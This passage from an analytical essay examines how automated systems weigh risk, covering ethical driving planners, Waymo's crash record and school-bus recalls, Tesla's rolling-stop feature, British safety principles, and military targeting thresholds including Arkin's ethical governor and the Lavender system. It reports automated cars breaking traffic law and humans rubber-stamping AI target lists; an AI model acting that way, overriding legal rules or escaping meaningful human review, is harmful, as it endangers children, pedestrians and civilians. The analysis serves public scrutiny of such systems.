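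Geisslinger could hardly see a difference between the paths of the selfish and ethical planners in any one scenario. A passenger or police officer watching the car would have little chance of telling which planner it was using. An outsider with the software could find out by running it many times, and this planner's code is public. Running all 2,000 scenarios takes around 48 hours, according to the code's online repository, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*.

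The scenarios are a poor guide to real accident numbers. Researchers wrote some of them by hand to be as difficult as possible, and the winning programs in a 2023 competition on the same platform solved only 36% to 50% of the problems. The other road users also follow fixed tracks and never react to the car. If the car slows down, a vehicle behind that would have braked in real traffic may run into it. This probably distorted the test of the risk cap. Lowering the cap to 0.00001 reduced the ethical planner's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but lowering it further to 0.000001 raised the harm to 12.73.

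The responsibility term, the most disputed part of the formula, also could not be tested because the other road users followed fixed tracks. They could not react, so avoiding a collision was always up to the car.

### Later planners

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, train a driving program by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out actions and learns from rewards and penalties. The program earns rewards for speed and progress, and is trained to keep a separate ethical risk score below a limit. That score weights J_B, J_E and J_M equally and has no responsibility term. Li and Okhrin trained the program on 1,300 real traffic situations recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo and tested it on 75 others.

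With the strictest limit, the average risk to other road users was 0.071 for the ethical version, 0.099 for a selfish version and 0.398 for a standard program without any ethical cost. The ethical version was also safer for its own car than the selfish one (0.029 against 0.041). Li and Okhrin conclude that considerate driving benefits the car as well, because road users react to one another. The evidence for this is mixed, since with the loosest limit the selfish version was safer for its own car. The risk to others also varied so much within each version that the gap between ethical and selfish is uncertain. The difference from the standard program is clearer. On a two-way road with a queue of oncoming traffic, the standard program tried to squeeze past a cyclist, while the ethical version stayed behind.

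The moral choices are harder to find in a program that learns. Its limit applies to the expected total cost over time, so it doesn't cap the danger to one cyclist at one moment, as R_max is meant to. The ethical cost treats all road users alike, but the reward sets different penalties for hitting them. The program gets 25 points for arriving, and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for leaving the road.

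*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) criticises the Munich planner for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. Two road users can face different risks from the same encounter, because one is lighter or didn't see the other coming. When a car overtakes through a driver's blind spot and cuts in, it may have precise information about its own next move, but the other driver doesn't. The paper is right about this kind of uncertainty, but it also wrongly suggests that the Munich planner ignores differences in severity. The planner's harm model assigns more harm to the lighter party.

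One planner estimates how predictable the car's movements are to everyone around it. In 683 simulated scenarios, researchers compared an egoistic version, which minimises the car's own risk, with an altruistic one that considers only the others and a collective one that counts both equally. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk of each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic version put the car in much more danger than the collective one did, without consistently making the others much safer. In one merging scenario, the collective version took a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict the car's movements and waited for a larger one when they couldn't.

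These results are also limited because the other traffic doesn't react. Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models that estimate it are still at an early stage. Morally, the collective version is close to minimising J_B, since it adds up risks regardless of how evenly they fall. It therefore doesn't settle how much total safety, if any, to give up for a fairer distribution.

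They also report an objection by Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), who argue in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the Munich planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can conflict. The first complaint has some force for the worst-off term, which goes back to the philosopher John Rawls. He was writing about the basic institutions of a society, not single manoeuvres. The second is less damaging because weights exist to settle conflicts between principles, but the weights then need their own justification.

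### Whether rule-breakers should get less protection

The Munich planner can give less weight to a road user's risk if that person breaks traffic rules, brings a heavy vehicle onto the road, or had more room to avoid the crash, as a driver who hits the car in front usually has. To detect rule-breaking, the planner calculates the area that each person could legally and physically reach in the time available. If a collision would happen outside a person's area, the planner treats that person as responsible for it.

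The discount can have a large effect. If the cyclist in the example above has run a red light and gets an *r* of 0.5, the tipping point moves from 0.2 to 0.4, so equality has to count for twice as much before the car leaves the cyclist more room. With the survey weights, w_E / w_B is about 0.22, just enough for the car to choose path B when nobody is at fault. An *r* of only 0.07 would switch the car to path A and raise the cyclist's risk from 0.3 to 0.7.

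The best argument for the discount is that it protects innocent third parties. If someone runs into the road, and the car can protect them only by swerving towards a cyclist who has done nothing wrong, it seems unfair to endanger the cyclist because of the other person's mistake. The German commission's rule that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't supports this view. Geisslinger and colleagues add that pedestrians may start stepping in front of self-driving cars because they know the cars will stop, and that a discount could discourage this. That effect seems doubtful, since pedestrians would have to know about the discount and fear it more than the car itself.

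A car also can't determine why somebody broke a rule. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a careless pedestrian differs from one who is running for their life. Small children, people with dementia and people who live on roads without a nearby crossing also break traffic rules. The woman in Tempe was crossing away from a crosswalk, so a planner with this discount might have given her safety less weight. A higher chance of death is a disproportionate penalty for an offence usually punished with a fine.

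Geisslinger replies that the discount isn't meant as a punishment and should only settle trade-offs in how risk is distributed. But in ordinary driving the planner adds risk to discomfort and slow progress, so discounting a jaywalker's risk also makes it count for less against the passenger's time, even when nobody else is in danger. The cap limits this effect. A better design would apply the discount only when protecting the rule-breaker would shift the danger to another person.

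The discount for heavy vehicles is easier to defend because it doesn't require the car to estimate who is at fault, and it reflects that drivers create most of the danger on the road. In the example, an *r* of 0.1 for both cars and 0 for the cyclist would lower the tipping point from 0.2 to 0.14, making the car more likely to leave the cyclist room.

### Who should choose the weights

Tolksdorf and colleagues note that the car's designers mainly choose the weights at present. Geisslinger and colleagues want them to come from "a social consensus agreed upon by all road users", but also suggest that different countries, cultures or even individuals might use different weights. Letting individuals choose would leave cyclists without a say, like the children on the German commission's hillside road, which is much the same reason that drivers can't choose their own speed limits.

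The survey behind the thesis, called the Ethical Vehicle Experiment, was meant to find out what people want. Each of its nine questions described two options affecting two unnamed people. In one question, one option gave the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and kept the second person safe. The other option gave the first person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second person a 20% chance of the greatest possible harm. Geisslinger calculated the weights that best fitted each participant's answers, then averaged the weights across participants.

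This comes closer to what engineers need than the Moral Machine did, because the outcomes are uncertain. Most participants also answered consistently. For 81% of them, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. But the final sample was only 247 people, recruited largely through social media. About 80% were men, and most were German and in their twenties. Individual weights varied widely, and the average is so close to the tipping point in the cyclist example that a slightly different group could have reversed the car's choice.

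Kirchmair and Paulo think the public has to decide such matters. In *Enter Technico*, a review of their book on self-driving cars, Hölzer (2025) calls this "a hard pill to swallow". People can't sensibly vote on an exponent like γ, but they can judge its consequences, for example by deciding how much extra risk a passenger should accept to halve a cyclist's risk.

They would also need to judge how much risk is worth taking to arrive sooner. The Ethical Vehicle Experiment covered only how to divide risk between people, not how to weigh it against travel time. Geisslinger set that weight by trial and error and kept it the same in all the tests, although it affects how much danger the car creates.

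## Whether being safer than human drivers is enough

A company could try to avoid defending each weight in its software by pointing to the overall result. If its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, it may seem fussy to ask how they divide the remaining risk. This is the argument from less total harm, and its simplest version has two premises:

1. Self-driving cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers.
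2. A policy that reduces injuries is justified.

Putting the cars on the road is therefore justified. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) gives a version of this argument, based on an analysis by the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, and treats the cars as a possible public health breakthrough.

### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence for the first premise comes from Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo does the analysis itself, comparing the crashes it has to report to the government with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas. It counts a crash if anyone was hurt, regardless of who was at fault.

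| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

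Waymo has an obvious interest in the answer, but it published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data. The comparison leaves out freeways, and these cities get hardly any snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Waymo adjusts for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day. It also has to estimate how many injury crashes human drivers never report to the police.

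Any of these adjustments could be somewhat wrong, but the gap is too large for such errors to explain. If human drivers had only half as many serious crashes as Waymo calculates, Waymo's cars would still have about 90% fewer.

Waymo's crash record is compared with that of all human drivers in the area, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. In simulations, Waymo also compares its software with an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. But nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so Waymo can't work out their real-world crash rate. Its record shows that the cars are safer than the average driver, but not how they compare with a good one.

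The record also covers only Waymo. It is weak evidence of how safe a competitor with different sensors and software would be, and because it combines many versions of Waymo's own software, it can't guarantee that the next update will be as safe.

A lower injury rate per mile doesn't guarantee fewer injuries in total, because cheap rides may encourage more travel. Waymo replies that overall driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel out the benefit, but this figure doesn't account for which trips its cars replace. Waymo's injury rate is about 18% of the human rate, so total injuries fall only if more than 18% of its miles replace human driving, assuming the rest replace travel that would have caused no crashes. Robotaxis probably meet this condition easily, since many of their passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi or their own car, though a ride that replaces a train journey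 adds a little danger.

### Why deaths are harder to compare

Deaths are so rare that a fleet can drive for years without revealing much about them. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many miles a fleet would need. American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so the chance of a death in any one mile, F, was 0.0000000109. A fleet exactly that dangerous would have a chance of (1 − F)ⁿ of driving n miles without killing anyone. To be 95% confident that a fleet is safer than this, one needs a distance at which that chance falls to 5%:

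(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 275 million miles.

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover this distance. This distance is also enough only if nobody dies along the way. By the same reasoning, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles if the cars are as dangerous as human drivers. Safer cars would need even more miles because they would have fewer deaths per mile.

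When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo has now driven nearly 275 million, but this doesn't settle whether its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths in the places where it drives, and it doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries. The figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles also covers every kind of American road and vehicle, including motorcycles, so it isn't the right benchmark for robotaxis on city streets.

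A contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except how far it has driven without an accident. Developers also have test results and engineering evidence from before the car reaches the road, and driving adds to the confidence they already have. Waymo, for example, simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

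A fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers very probably kills fewer people too. It could still have a rare fault that kills several people at once, and that fault might not show up in a few hundred million miles of driving. The claim that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers is therefore well supported for injuries where Waymo operates, likely true for deaths there, and unproven for companies that have published less data.

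### Who gets the benefit

A policy can reduce total injuries and still make some people less safe. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 900 people in cars and 100 pedestrians each year, while self-driving cars would injure 300 people in cars and 150 pedestrians. Total injuries would fall by more than half, but pedestrian injuries would rise by 50%. Someone who never rides in the cars could reasonably object to facing more risk so that other people are safer.

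Waymo's figures don't show this pattern. Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all fell by more than 80%. The smallest drop was in rear-end crashes, which mostly endanger people in vehicles. But Waymo doesn't give separate figures for children, old people or wheelchair users, so a gain for pedestrians in general could hide a loss for one of these groups.

Even if every group becomes safer, software errors that a human driver would never have made will hurt some people. The German ethics commission's vaccination argument applies to them, because the policy also lowered their risk before anyone knew who would be hurt.

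That argument doesn't cover harm that the company could easily have prevented. A vaccine maker can't excuse a contaminated batch by pointing to the lives the vaccine has saved, because it could have saved those lives without contaminating the batch. Similarly, a company that knows of a fault in its cars should compare them with repaired cars as well as with human drivers. The second premise is too loose because it requires only that a policy be better than the status quo. Someone who wants the least total harm should also want the repair.

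### The school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove past it while its lights were still flashing.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing with NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo had designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. This method sometimes led the software to classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on. In these cases the software put the bus's progress ahead of a child's safety, though nobody at Waymo seems to have decided that it should.

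The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December, reporting 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The Austin school district counted 19 violations. In one, a Waymo passed a school bus "while the student was still in the road", according to a district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving at times when children were getting on and off buses. In an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo said it believed its update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but the district had recorded five more incidents in November after Waymo reported making changes (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall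 to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

Waymo's defence applies the argument that less total harm is better to a single situation. It partly answers the district's request, because if the cars stayed away from schools, some passengers would travel with human drivers, who also pass school buses. Testing the defence would require comparing the share of school buses that Waymo's cars pass, out of those they meet, with the share that human drivers pass. Even if Waymo is right, that doesn't justify leaving a fault unfixed once its engineers have found it.

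An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 supports both sides. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Its software then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

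The human drivers' behaviour makes Waymo's comparison more plausible. But the software had stopped correctly, and Waymo had designed it to act on the assistant's answer. Waiting until the stop arms folded in would have had almost no downside, since the car had no passenger to delay.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished the update. Waymo says it has not received a school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). A later change may have solved the problem, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and acts on it.

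The school bus incidents in the recall hurt nobody, so they don't affect Waymo's injury record. The average injury rate can therefore look excellent even while the cars repeatedly put children at risk. In June 2026 Waymo also recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis that might drive into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

A company can't find every fault before its cars go on the road, and Waymo cites a RAND study which found that introducing cars slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. These are good reasons not to demand perfection, but they don't apply to a known fault that the company can fix, or avoid with a temporary restriction, while the rest of the service continues.

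### Tesla's rolling stops

Waymo's cars broke the law because two parts of the software interacted badly, whereas Tesla deliberately programmed its cars to commit a traffic violation. Some versions of its "Full Self-Driving" test software had a "rolling stop" feature, which let the car roll through an all-way stop sign at up to 5.6 mph. The feature worked only on slower roads with good visibility, and only if the car had detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection. Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in early 2022 and disabled the feature with a software update. It told NHTSA that it knew of no crashes or injuries.

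Tesla had a reasonable case for letting its cars roll through stop signs. Many human drivers do it, a full stop at an empty intersection protects nobody, and the driver behind may not expect one. The person at the wheel of the Tesla also had to supervise it and could brake.

However, the car could miss someone, and a full stop gives both the sensors and the supervising driver more time to detect that person. People crossing the road also rely on cars to stop, especially if they are blind or too young to judge a car's speed. They bore most of the added risk, while the people in the car saved a few seconds. A clean safety record over a short period can't show that this was fair. The decision also wasn't Tesla's alone to make, because lawmakers had already required a full stop.

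### The standard in Great Britain

Great Britain has set a legal test that goes beyond reducing total harm. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Self-driving cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and they should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Department for Transport's June consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), contains ten draft principles. The transport secretary would have to consider them when deciding whether to authorise a car, and would have to report each year on the cars' performance.

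The consultation closed on 9 September. The government appears not to have published a decision by early December. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final version to go to Parliament in 2027.

The British legal benchmark for safe human driving is "careful and competent". This is a higher standard than average driving, because the average driver may be skilled but distracted, tired or drunk. A car could therefore be safer than the average driver and still fall short of the benchmark. The department cites Waymo's crash record as encouraging evidence, but acknowledges that it compares one company's cars with average drivers in another country.

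The Act would allow a higher standard, and some people who answered an earlier call for evidence wanted one. According to the Department for Transport's summary of the 80 responses, several respondents argued that the public expects more of a machine than of a person, as it does with trains and aircraft. The department decided against a higher standard because nobody had defined a measurable one above "careful and competent". It also wanted to match a planned United Nations regulation and avoid delaying the cars' benefits.

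The worry about delay is another form of the argument from less total harm. It is fairly convincing here, because a stricter standard wouldn't protect anyone if it couldn't be measured. But it doesn't show that the current standard is clear enough. The department found no agreed definition of careful and competent driving. It relies instead on behaviours such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to the weather, and it expects cars that behave this way to be as safe as human drivers who do the same.

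That expectation could prove wrong, because software can pass every test and then fail in a way that a careful person wouldn't. But testing behaviour has an advantage over counting injuries, because a car that drives past a school bus fails the test at once, whether or not it hits anybody.

The department also rejected a numerical target, such as requiring self-driving cars to have a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials will for some time be too small to produce statistically significant results, and collision figures become available only after the government has authorised a car. Crash rates also vary between roads, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions.

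Kalra and Paddock's calculation supports the decision not to require a number before authorisation. The case for leaving a number out of the annual reports is weaker, because a large fleet would eventually produce enough data, and without a number the government can call almost any improvement a success. Some respondents proposed testing for sound engineering at the start and comparing the cars with human drivers later.

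#### Risk to particular groups

The sixth principle addresses the main weakness in the argument that reducing total harm is enough. Under this principle, cars should improve safety for all and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The department goes further when explaining its aims, saying that better overall safety shouldn't come at the expense of any group.

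These are different standards. If the cars halved total injuries but raised injuries to cyclists by 5%, this would be at the cyclists' expense, but an official could still call the increase proportionate. The draft also doesn't specify how finely to divide people into groups, so it could allow a car that is safer for pedestrians in general but more dangerous for those in wheelchairs. No disability group responded to the call for evidence. The seventh principle mentions disabled people, along with children, older adults, cyclists and others, but only to say that cars should interact safely with them and be considerate.

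*Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (Department for Transport, 2026) describes six public workshops that the department also commissioned in three locations. Participants moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard, and liked it better once they understood that it required better driving than the average driver's. Many found the phrase ambiguous. One suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and others liked the idea. Workshops give people time to consider trade-offs, unlike a quick online survey, but six of them can't establish what the whole country would accept. Support for a phrase that many participants found ambiguous also gives little guidance on how much extra risk a cyclist should bear.

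#### Explainability

The draft has no principle on explainability, which roughly means being able to find out why a car did what it did. The department thinks other parts of the regulations should cover both this and cyber security. It cites a separate paper for its cyber security plans, but none for explainability.

Keeping safety and explainability separate makes some sense, because a car can drive safely even if nobody can explain its decisions, and an explainable car can be dangerous. But the sixth principle is hard to enforce without explanations. An examiner on a test drive would struggle to tell a selfish planner from an ethical one, just as Geisslinger did. Injury figures might eventually show that one group was worse off, but only after people in that group had been hurt. In the school-bus case, Waymo could fix the ranking of priorities because its engineers could trace the cars'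 behaviour to it.

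## How limits on civilian deaths are set in targeting systems

Civilian deaths in a military strike, unlike pedestrian deaths caused by self-driving cars, can occur even when everything goes to plan, and the law of war sometimes allows them. Its rule of distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objects. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, such as checking what a building is used for.

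Neither rule contains a number, so an armed force that plans hundreds of strikes sets more definite standards for how sure its officers must be that a target is military and how they should estimate the harm to civilians. It may also set a casualty threshold, the number of expected civilian deaths above which the rules bar a strike or require a more senior officer to approve it.

The threshold rule for false alarms and misses suggests that the certainty required for an attack should depend on the target. Schmitt and Schauss, two specialists in the law of war, observe in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) that abstract discussions tend to treat it as fixed. The earlier figure of 99% assumed that killing a civilian by mistake is 99 times worse than letting a fighter go. Letting go a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a town might be 11 times worse than letting the fighter go,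 which would lower the required certainty to 99/(99 + 11), or 90%.

### How the US military estimates civilian harm

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the American procedure as it stood in that year. A classified version has since replaced it. Officers had to answer five questions before an attack:

1. Have we positively identified the target?
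2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Can we spare them with a different weapon or method and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties do we expect?
5. Are these excessive relative to the military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

Analysts begin by drawing a hazard area around the target and looking for civilian buildings inside it. If they find any, they try to shrink the area, for example by choosing a smaller bomb or a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground. The size of the area is a moral choice. In the first three of the method's five levels, the edge of the area is where an unprotected person standing in the open has a less than 10% chance of a serious wound, so people just outside it can still be hurt but are not counted.

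If no available weapon clears the area, the analysts estimate casualties for each building:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet / 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor.

For guided bombs, the casualty factor is 1 if the building reaches into the inner half of the hazard area and 0.25 if it lies only in the outer half. Suppose 3,000 square feet of an apartment block lie inside the area, with four people per 1,000 square feet at night and one by day. With a factor of 1, the estimate is 12 casualties at night and 3 by day. If the threshold is 5, the commander may attack by day without higher approval. With a factor of 0.25, the night estimate drops to 3, and the commander may attack at any hour. When every estimate exceeded the threshold, the defence secretary or the president had to approve the strike, unless they had delegated that power.

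The method leaves out passing cars and pedestrians whose presence nobody could predict, as well as secondary explosions. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that ISIS had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. According to Defense Daily, the general who approved the strike didn't know the civilians were in the building.

McNeal, in *Guest Post*, defends the American procedure as rigorous and the accompanying rules of engagement as fairly protective. Marc Garlasco, who helped choose targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that the military never compares the deaths it predicts with the deaths that occur. His team estimated an area's population from old census figures. The Pentagon replied that it updates its methods routinely, but that isolating the effect of any one tool is generally impractical. McNeal and Garlasco could both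 be right, because analysts can follow every step carefully and still use a formula that is wrong by a factor of three, an error that only a comparison with actual deaths would reveal.

### How the American threshold has varied

The American term for the threshold was the non-combatant cut-off value. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, traces it to the first day of the war in Afghanistan in October 2001. A drone crew had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people near him were fighters. Commanders then wanted a number agreed in advance, so that lawyers couldn't overrule them on the spot. On this account, the threshold began partly as permission to kill bystanders, although it later also worked as a restraint.

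The limit was 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. For much of Barack Obama's presidency it was zero for most targets, though it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) describes limits of 10 or more in parts of the Iraqi city of Ramadi, which sometimes applied to a single block for a few hours. According to an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (2017), the limits varied by region for political reasons.

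A threshold restrains an officer only if the next officer up sometimes refuses requests to exceed it. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin at night to ask for a limit of 15, and said Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". Gersten may have asked only when the case was strong, but if approval is certain, having to ask does little except make the officer pause and leave a record.

The Pentagon dropped the cut-off value in 2018, saying it was neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, told Defense Daily that lower limits lead to fewer civilian deaths because commanders get a clear message from the top. David Deptula, a retired general, argued that a limit of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and gives groups like ISIS more time to commit atrocities. His argument about total harm depends on evidence that stricter limits lengthen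 wars enough to cause more deaths than they prevent, and he didn't offer any figures.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed building such checks into autonomous weapons. His "ethical governor" is a program that sits between the software proposing an attack and the weapon itself. Arkin and two colleagues tested a prototype on a simulated drone. It worked in four steps:

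1. Check that the drone has identified the target with enough confidence for this mission.
2. Check the attack against a list of prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking hospitals. A single violation blocks it.
3. Check that the mission's orders actually require an attack on this kind of target.
4. Search for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least civilian harm, and block the attack if the harm is still too great for the target's importance.

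In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy had stopped near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose a release point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

The prohibitions suit software fairly well, provided the sensors and maps are right. Given a correct map, a program can check whether a hospital lies within a blast radius, and fatigue or anger won't cause it to skip the check. Arkin's team made the large assumption that machines would eventually be able to identify targets accurately in combat.

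Proportionality is much harder to program. The prototype rated each target's military importance from 1 to 5, then used a table to look up how much civilian harm was acceptable. A rating of 2 justified "low" harm and a rating of 5 justified "high" harm. The researchers made up these values for the demonstration. In a real weapon, setting the values would be the moral choice, and the program would only apply them.

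Extending the threshold rule shows where the difficulty lies, because a strike on the right target can still kill bystanders. Let B be the expected loss from their deaths, and keep *p* for the probability that the target is genuine, F for a mistaken attack and M for a missed target. Attacking costs (1 − *p*) × F + B, and holding fire costs *p* × M, so attacking is better only when

*p* > (F + B) / (F + M).

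With F at 99 and M at 1, a B of 0.5 raises the required confidence from 99% to 99.5%. If B reaches 1, the required confidence rises to 100%, and no identification is certain enough to justify the attack.

This captures part of what proportionality is for, but someone still has to measure a fighter's escape and a family's death in the same unit. The value of a target also depends on the rest of the campaign. A bridge may matter far less the day after an offensive than the day before. The law forbids excessive harm, but harm greater than the military advantage isn't necessarily excessive. Software can help estimate the harm, but reasonable commanders who agree on the estimate may still disagree about whether the harm is excessive.

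Arkin told the technology writer Hyman that the system would also report to military lawyers, which might discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. Arkin didn't know whether the Pentagon would ever use it.

### Lavender

The most detailed reports of high casualty thresholds in recent years concern Israel's war in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, describes an AI system of the same name that marked people as suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender was a decision-support system, because officers still had to approve each strike. The investigation's sources were unnamed intelligence officers who had used the system.

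Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and marked as many as 37,000 of them, according to Fortune (2024). The sources put its accuracy at about 90%. If that rate held for everyone it marked, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Abraham reports that officers could adopt the list without thoroughly checking why the system had chosen someone. They described their own review as a "rubber stamp" that sometimes took 20 seconds, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

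The limit on civilian deaths depended on the target's rank. Sources said the military allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a low-level Hamas member and as many as 100 for a commander (Nordot). According to a summary by IMEMC, automated software miscounted the civilians in each household, and the intended target was sometimes not at home when the bomb fell.

The Israeli military disputes the central claim, denying that it uses AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*. It says its systems only advise analysts and that people make the key decisions. In both accounts, a human approved the strikes, but they differ on how much that human did. Outsiders can't settle this without the military's records.

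A person's score matters only in relation to the cut-off for marking them. If a tenth of the marked people were errors, the least certain cases must have had at most a 90% chance of being militants. If bystanders are left out of the calculation, anyone who knew this and approved those strikes treated a mistaken killing as at most nine times worse than letting a militant go.

### Why the limit can matter more than accuracy

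The casualty threshold used with Lavender may have put more people at risk than the system's errors, which drew much of the criticism. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes with a system that misidentifies 10% of targets, and the army allows 15 bystander deaths per strike. It then accepts ten mistaken targets and up to 1,500 bystander deaths.

A system with an error rate of 1% would spare nine of the mistaken targets, but the ceiling on bystander deaths would still be 1,500. Lowering the limit from 15 to 14 would cut that ceiling by 100.

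The 1,500 is a maximum, and many strikes would kill fewer bystanders or none. The expected number of civilians killed per strike is *e* + *b*, where *e* is the share of targets who are really civilians and *b* is the average number of bystanders killed. If *e* is 10%, bystanders account for most of the civilian deaths once *b* exceeds 0.1, or one bystander for every ten strikes.

Accuracy also matters because the ten mistaken strikes could kill as many as 150 bystanders without any military advantage to weigh against their deaths. If an army keeps its limit close to zero, errors become the main danger. This fits a footnote in the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, which says that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets.

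### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. The school's block also contained buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which Just Security describes as a lawful target.

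Within two weeks, according to press reports, a US military investigation had preliminarily found American forces responsible and concluded that they had relied on outdated targeting data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites these reports as evidence that the military failed to take all feasible precautions. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note saying the building was a school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform.

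The Pentagon used the Maven Smart System in its campaign against Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as software that combines data from many sources, identifies high-priority targets and helps choose weapons for them. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review of a strike on an Iranian school, citing officials involved in the review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, relays the story under a headline that overstates it. The review reportedly listed overreliance on AI as a cause alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts.

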